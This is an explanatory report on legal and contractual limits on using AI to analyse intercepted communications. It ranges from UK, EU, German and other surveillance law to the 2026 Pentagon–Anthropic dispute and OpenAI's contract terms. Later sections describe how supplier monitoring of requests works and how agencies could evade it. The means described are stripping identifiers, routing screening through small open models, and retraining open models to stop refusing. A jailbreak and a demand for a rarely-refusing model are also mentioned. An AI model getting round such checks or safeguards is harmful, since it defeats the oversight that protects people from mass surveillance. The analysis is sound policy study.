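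The Act gives extra protection to people known to be in the British Islands. An analyst generally needs a separate warrant to search for such a person's messages using their name, number or other identifying details. The commissioners approved 104 of these warrants for intercepted material in 2024.

As with the American rules, an analyst who asks a model about a topic without referring to a particular person might not need the extra warrant. The criminal penalty for improper selection wouldn't help much, since it applies only to someone who knows or believes that the selection breaks the rules.

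### Datasets and the 2024 changes

British agencies can also hold bulk personal datasets, which contain information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies. Passport or travel records, for example, could help a model identify the speaker in an intercepted call.

After the agencies lobbied for changes, Parliament relaxed some of the rules on these datasets in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024. The Act created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, and it lets a judge approve a whole category of them in advance.

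IPCO doesn't accept that using a dataset to train a model places it in the category with lighter safeguards, even if no person reads the entries. It wrote that the purpose of the model "might actually suggest the contrary".

The 2024 Act also introduced a warrant for examining datasets that stay on another organisation's computers. IPCO expects the agencies' use of these datasets to be difficult to audit, because a full record may be technically impossible to keep and the agencies don't want to leave an outside organisation with a list of the people they are interested in.

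### What the British watchdog has done about AI

Privacy International reported in November 2026 that Britain continues to exempt the intelligence agencies "from many rules" even when it regulates AI. The group concluded that the agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences". In earlier evidence to a parliamentary committee, Privacy International (2025) argued that the government had missed many opportunities over nearly a decade to develop a legal basis for AI tools.

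In the United Kingdom, an agency needs the same warrants whether a person or an AI model analyses intercepted messages, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) can inspect both kinds of analysis. In 2024 IPCO defined which uses of AI it would oversee, including software that analyses intercepted data or helps decide what to keep, share or delete. It is particularly concerned with whether AI increases the "scale, speed or depth of intrusion". Its inspectors now use the definition, though at the time of the 2024 report they were still finding out how public authorities used AI.

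IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel has also published the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), a list of questions for anyone assessing an AI model. Its questions cover, for example, the effects of false alarms and whether people can realistically check the results as fast as the model produces them. Another question concerns chains in which one model's output goes straight into the next without human intervention, as it does in most of a filtering cascade.

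The panel's questions build on a framework that Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) developed for the Alan Turing Institute to judge the intrusion that automated analysis may itself cause. That framework is hard to reconcile with Posner's view that only a human search raises legal issues. The panel's questions are neither IPCO policy nor a legal test, so an agency that gave poor answers would not necessarily be breaking the law.

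The watchdog's budget is also limited. It was £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, although the number of applications the watchdog handles was rising. The watchdog warned that further cuts might make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

### Where AI law stops

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most extensive AI law in force, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency.

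The Act bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police in the EU must obey that ban in ordinary criminal work, but an intelligence agency could run the same software on intercepted messages for national security. If the agency then gave the software to the police for criminal investigations, the Act would apply to that use. Statewatch's *Automating authority*, a study of AI in European policing and border control, calls the security exemptions a "cop out".

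The Council of Europe, which includes the Strasbourg court, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Countries do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security. Those activities must still comply with international human-rights law, so Article 8 and the 2021 judgments continue to apply.

Data-protection law places some limits on British intelligence agencies. *Scope and key definitions*, from Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, explains that the agencies are outside the UK's general data-protection regulation but must follow a separate part of the Data Protection Act. That part restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. But it allows them where the law authorises them, and the agencies can set aside many of its duties when national security requires it.

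The EU's general data-protection rules don't cover national security. But the Court of Justice held in 2020 that EU privacy law applies when a government makes phone or internet companies keep data or hand it over. If an agency taps a cable without imposing any duty on a company, that law doesn't apply, and people have to rely on national law and the European Court of Human Rights.

### Germany's new rules

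Germany has gone further than most countries in protecting people abroad from surveillance. In May 2020 its Constitutional Court ruled that the constitutional right to private communications also protects foreigners outside Germany from its foreign intelligence service, the BND. Parliament had to rewrite the law governing the BND, and the new version took full effect in 2022.

The BND may now intercept traffic from no more than 30% of existing telecommunications networks. When it collects the content of messages in bulk, it must use search terms. A new council with court-like powers checks whether the BND's surveillance is legal.

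The requirement for search terms may not prevent the BND from having a model read everything. If "messages about obtaining explosives" counts as a search term, the BND could have a model compare every message with it. When the legislature wrote the rule, a search term usually meant a phone number, an email address or a word. A court would have to decide whether a question put to a language model also counts as a search term.

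The cap is also less strict than it sounds. Thirty per cent of the world's networks could carry far more calls than the BND could have translated by hand. A limit on the number of messages its software may analyse would restrict the use of a language model more directly.

In 2024 Germany's Constitutional Court found faults in a separate law on intercepting traffic between Germany and other countries to detect cyber threats, partly because it protected foreigners' most private communications too weakly. The court gave parliament until the end of 2026 to correct the law.

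### States that compel access

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to give technical help to the police and security services. The Counterterrorism Law also requires them to provide technical access and decryption to help prevent and investigate terrorism. Together, these laws could give the security services messages in the readable form that a language model needs to analyse them.

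Chinese law does limit these powers. The duty to cooperate applies only "in accordance with the law", intelligence agencies must respect human rights, and intrusive technical measures need strict approval. China's constitution also protects private correspondence, except where state security or a criminal investigation requires otherwise. But the approval comes from within the state's security system, and companies can't challenge a request in an independent court. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a model that the police run for themselves.

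Russian law looks stricter on paper. The police and the FSB generally need a judge's order to intercept someone's calls, but in urgent cases they can start first and get the order within 48 hours. The Strasbourg court found in *Roman Zakharov* that Russian judges did not properly check whether there was a reasonable suspicion against the person. SORM also lets the police and the FSB intercept calls without showing the operator an order.

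Outside pressure on Russia has also weakened. The country stopped being a party to the European Convention in September 2022, so the Strasbourg court can't hear complaints about anything Russia has done since. A Russian law passed in June 2022 bars the authorities from carrying out the court's judgments that took effect after 15 March 2022.

Some democracies also have weak controls. India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 lets senior officials order the interception of a class of messages, or of messages "relating to any particular subject", on grounds such as public safety and state security. A committee of other officials reviews the orders, and no judge has to approve them. The wording about subjects comes from an 1885 telegraph law. Finding every message on a subject on a modern network requires software to examine all messages, so language models could make this old, rather impractical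 power usable.

### People abroad

Most of these systems protect residents better than foreigners. Britain aims its bulk interception at communications with people abroad, while Sweden bans interception when both the sender and the receiver are in Sweden. The law governing Germany's BND gives Germans the most protection, other EU citizens less, and everyone else the least. American law also distinguishes US persons from foreigners.

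Governments can defend weaker safeguards for people abroad. They have police and courts to deal with threats at home, but often can't investigate people abroad except by intercepting their communications. A foreign government also usually can't arrest the people whose messages it reads. That limit protects people less if they later cross the border or have family there, and it does little for a dissident if the foreign agency passes his messages to his own government.

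European human rights law gives foreigners abroad some protection. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), two men, one living in the United States and the other in Germany, complained that British agencies might have intercepted their messages. Britain argued that the European Convention on Human Rights didn't protect them because they were abroad. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed because the interference happened in Britain, where the agencies searched and examined the messages. The same reasoning should cover a model that analyses a foreigner's calls on a British server. It is less clear whether it covers a model that an ally runs if the ally sends Britain only the answers.

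### Sharing between allies

Two allied countries that each restrict spying on their own residents could collect the communications of each other's residents and exchange the results, leaving residents of both with little protection. The European Court of Human Rights counted at least 39 European countries that had intelligence-sharing agreements or could make them. Britain's partners in the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) could use their own systems to access some of what GCHQ intercepted.

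British officials can't ask a foreign agency to intercept the communications of someone they believe is in the British Islands unless they already have a suitable warrant. The rule doesn't cover material that an ally offers without being asked.

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights voted 12 to 5 to approve Britain's rules for requesting and receiving intelligence from foreign agencies, according to the court's press release on the judgment, *UK surveillance regime* (2021). Dissenting judges stressed the need to stop states using foreign intelligence to get round their own law.

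The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) has found that GCHQ has no legal duty to refer a foreign partner's report to a Judicial Commissioner if the report contains a lawyer's confidential advice, as it might if it had intercepted the advice itself. GCHQ refers such reports voluntarily, but IPCO wants the government to make the practice a legal requirement.

The European Court of Human Rights required a country that sends intercepted material abroad to make sure that the recipient can store it securely and prevent abuse, and required independent oversight of the transfers. Language models make it harder to decide what counts as material. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* covers copies, extracts and summaries that identify their contents as obtained under a bulk interception warrant. It also covers records that refer to interception and identify the people involved. An agency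 might instead share a list of risk scores, or a model trained on millions of intercepted calls. Neither has to mention interception, so it is doubtful that those definitions would cover them, although general data-protection and human-rights duties could still apply.

### Attempts at an international rule

No treaty specifically limits how states may use AI to analyse foreigners' communications. The main UN human-rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, bans arbitrary interference with privacy, but the United States has long maintained that the treaty protects only people on a country's own territory. In 2013, a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution expressed concern about cross-border surveillance.

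The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a declaration in 2022 on how governments should obtain personal data from companies. The declaration calls for legal limits, prior approval, independent oversight and a means of redress, whatever the person's nationality. It too is non-binding, and it doesn't cover agencies that take messages directly from cables.

President Biden's 2022 order on intelligence collection lets people from approved countries, including EU members, complain about American surveillance. A special review court within the executive branch can order the agencies to correct a violation. But complainants never learn whether the agencies intercepted anything, and another president could revoke the order.

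Convention 108+, a modernised version of the Council of Europe's data-protection treaty, would require independent and effective supervision even of data processing for national security. Countries outside Europe can join. It needed 38 ratifications to take effect and still had fewer in 2025. In 2018 the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, Joseph Cannataci, published a draft agreement on government surveillance, but states never adopted it.

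## Limits set by the companies that supply models

AI laws mostly do not cover intelligence work, but a company that supplies a model can restrict its use by contract. In 2026, two such restrictions led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The lawsuits that followed showed that a supplier can see little of what a government does with its model.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

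American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

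In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services.

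Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei objected that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On 26 February he refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

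The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

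### Who decides what counts as mass surveillance

The Pentagon argued that the law already protected Americans, so Anthropic's contract didn't need to. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want to do it, according to the radio station WFMD. On that view, a contractual ban would mainly give the company a say in what the ban meant. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. An unelected executive could then hold up an operation that government lawyers had approved.

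Anthropic answered that the law allows too much. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. "Any lawful use" would permit this, since the courts have left most purchased data outside the Fourth Amendment. In his emails to Michael, Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, filed a brief supporting Anthropic that described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

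Parnell and Amodei could both be right. If "mass surveillance" means only what the law forbids, the Pentagon could avoid it and still use a model to profile millions of people from purchased data. So Anthropic was right that its ban added a restriction beyond the law. The Pentagon had a stronger argument about who should set the rule, because Congress can bind every supplier and answers to voters. But Congress has not set one, and until it does, removing the contractual ban leaves no rule on this kind of analysis.

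### Where the designation stands

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon had first claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later it dropped that claim and argued that the company might sabotage a future version. Lin noted that the government was also discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which made little sense if officials thought the company was a saboteur. She struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

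The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that refused to allow these uses. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised.

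The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it can't stop them from using it in work for other customers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

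Anthropic told Lin that the measures she had suspended could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, so other suppliers now know that a refusal can be expensive. A smaller company facing similar measures might go out of business before it could win in court.

### What the other contracts allow

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It published excerpts and revised them a few days later, after public criticism. The revised wording bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including surveillance that uses personal data the government has bought. OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote in a personal post on Windows on Theory that the agreement also excluded the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies for the time being. OpenAI's leaders promised to announce any change to this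 exclusion.

OpenAI's written terms with the Pentagon include much of what Anthropic had asked for. The word "intentionally" weakens them, because much of the surveillance of Americans is a by-product of watching someone else. If an analyst asks a model about a foreign company and the answer describes an American employee's private life, the Pentagon could say it never intended to watch her.

In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater," though he was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw a supplier's role very differently. He told employees with opinions about particular military strikes, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt.

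The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its model with "minimal refusal rates", according to a contract document reported by Biddle (2026) in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The Intercept obtained the document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and published it in September 2026. Companies train models to refuse some requests, and these refusals work even when the company cannot see what the customer is doing. If a model almost never refused, the only restraints would be the contract and any separate monitoring.

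OpenAI said that the document was an earlier draft and that it had rejected the clause. The Pentagon also called the document a draft. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. Another document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicated that they had agreed to a contract with the same version number. A government lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. These records are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but they leave open whether OpenAI agreed to supply one.

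The NSA accepted terms that the rest of the Pentagon had rejected. In May 2026 officials said that its classified contract with Anthropic, then nearly complete, would keep the model away from Americans' data and would not include an "any lawful use" term. The White House wanted other companies to use the contract as a template, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials said the NSA and the CIA could accept such limits because the law already restricts what they may collect on Americans.

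The known terms compare as follows:

| Contract | Surveillance of Americans | Surveillance of foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, until the break | No mass surveillance | Allowed, including analysis of foreign intelligence |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon, March 2026 | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Mass surveillance not ruled out |
| Other large technology companies and the Pentagon, May 2026 | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |
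| Anthropic and the NSA, as reported in May 2026 | No use on Americans' data | No limit reported |

The limit on the NSA has the strictest wording but may be the hardest to apply. The agency's foreign intercepts include messages from Americans, which are often hard to recognise. If the contract's limit covers all of those messages, the NSA would have to find and remove them before giving the rest to the model. If it covers only data the agency already knows to be American, many Americans' messages would reach the model.

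### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

The NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June for reasons that had no obvious connection to these terms. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to vetted organisations and a more restricted version, Fable 5, to everyone else. The Trump administration then imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic shut off access to them on 12 June. Techdirt reported that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, had prompted the controls, and that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had told the government about it.

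DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 by 24 June. The agency had been using it to find weaknesses in software, according to Iran Herald's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, a Russian state outlet's summary of a New York Times story. If so, the cutoff is weak evidence of how the NSA analyses intercepted calls.

Three days later, the government let Anthropic restore the model to selected organisations, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026). There seems to be no public confirmation that the affected parts of the NSA were among those organisations.

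The episode shows that an agency can suddenly lose a model it depends on, but the pressure came from the White House, not from a supplier enforcing its own limits. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's own systems. The affected staff were therefore probably either using the model through a service that someone outside the agency controlled or ordered to stop using it.

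### Whether a supplier would notice mass use

In support of such limits, Barak argues that a set of safeguards cannot be perfect but "does not need to be perfect" to prevent mass surveillance, because of the "mass" nature of the activity.

Suppose an agency sends a model 10 million requests a day, and a monitoring program flags 10% of forbidden requests and 0.1% of permitted ones. If all the requests are permitted, the program produces 10,000 flags a day. If a million of them are for forbidden surveillance, it produces 109,000, an increase that anyone watching the total would notice even though the program misses nine forbidden requests in ten. But if an official makes 50 requests about one political opponent, they add about five flags to the usual 10,000, which is too few to notice.

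Barak is therefore right about mass use if the program can recognise a forbidden request and the flags reach someone willing to act on them.

Suppliers would find it difficult to recognise a forbidden request because "summarise this call" looks the same whether the speakers are in Boston or Beirut. An agency could also remove phone numbers and other identifying details before sending the transcript. A high volume of requests wouldn't show that they were forbidden, since lawful foreign intelligence can involve just as many calls.

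Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon did not meet the second condition. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's ban was "purely contractual". The version of Claude made for national-security customers recorded a risk score for each request, but the scoring program could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the requests or the scores, so only the customer would have known if the number of flags had jumped.

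OpenAI's arrangement looks better designed. Barak says it lets the company run its own safeguards and place its own engineers alongside users. A safeguard that can block a request works even if nobody reports the request. But engineers working on classified projects can't freely tell the public, or most of their colleagues, what they see. They might also depend on the Pentagon for their security clearances, which gives them a reason not to complain. Barak wrote that it was too soon to know whether the conditions were sufficient.

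Suppliers' record of enforcing their limits is not encouraging so far. Microsoft cut off some of the Israeli defence ministry's services only after journalists reported on Unit 8200's archive. The archive was on Microsoft's own cloud, where a supplier has more control than it does inside a classified network.

### Foreigners, new terms and rival suppliers

Even a perfectly enforced ban on domestic surveillance would protect few of the people whose communications the NSA intercepts, because "domestic" covers people in the United States and most of the agency's work concerns people elsewhere. Barak admits he worries that mass surveillance of other countries' citizens isn't ruled out. The published terms would not stop an agency from running every call in a foreign country through a filtering cascade. Another government might get a similar contract that protects its own citizens but allows it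 to watch Americans.

Contracts can also change quickly. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks, and OpenAI tightened its wording within days. The public learned of these changes because both companies had reasons to publicise them. If an agency and a supplier quietly amended a classified contract, outsiders might never find out.

One company's refusal has limited effect if a state can turn to its rivals. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with several of the industry's largest companies to expand its use of AI, including on classified networks, and those companies accepted "any lawful use". Anthropic's refusal may have deprived the Pentagon of a model it valued, but the department still had models from other companies.

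The White House's plan to use the NSA contract as a template could partly solve this problem. If every leading company insisted on the same exclusion for Americans' data, the agency couldn't avoid it by switching suppliers. But a later White House could ask for "any lawful use" instead.

### Models that need no supplier

The most serious weakness of these limits is that an agency can screen calls without using any of these companies' services. Developers publish many models as open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own chips. The developer can't change or switch off those copies, or see how people use them. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests.

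The availability of downloadable models matters more for screening than for most other uses of AI because screening uses small models. The speech recogniser Parakeet is free to download, and so are many language models of the size needed for the first filter. An agency could use these without permission from Anthropic or OpenAI, though it would still need permission to buy or use the chips.

Some open models have licences that restrict their use, but the restrictions are hard to enforce. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use and espionage. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutions, had used a Llama model to build a tool for processing intelligence. A few days later, Meta announced that American national-security agencies could use Llama despite those terms.

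Small open models also weaken Barak's argument about scale, because in a filtering cascade the small model does the mass screening. If an agency used one to read transcripts of all 800 billion American calls in a year and sent one in 100,000 to a commercial frontier model, the commercial supplier would receive 8 million transcripts a year, or about 22,000 a day. A large agency might send that many in ordinary foreign intelligence work, so the supplier could not tell from the number that software had examined everyone's calls first.

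A supplier's refusal can still hinder work that needs a frontier model, such as having an agent piece together a person's life from years of calls and purchased records. Open models can attempt this too, but an agency that uses a weaker one will probably get more errors or need more staff to check the results. A refusal can also cause delay, as it did when OpenAI turned down Unit 8200 and the unit trained its own model instead.

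Companies that supply computing may have more influence than companies that supply models, because even an open model needs chips to run on. A state that rents chips can lose access to them, whichever model it uses. But a small country with a fast speech recogniser for its language needs only a few hundred chips to screen its calls, and a government that owns that many can run the whole system without a rental company.
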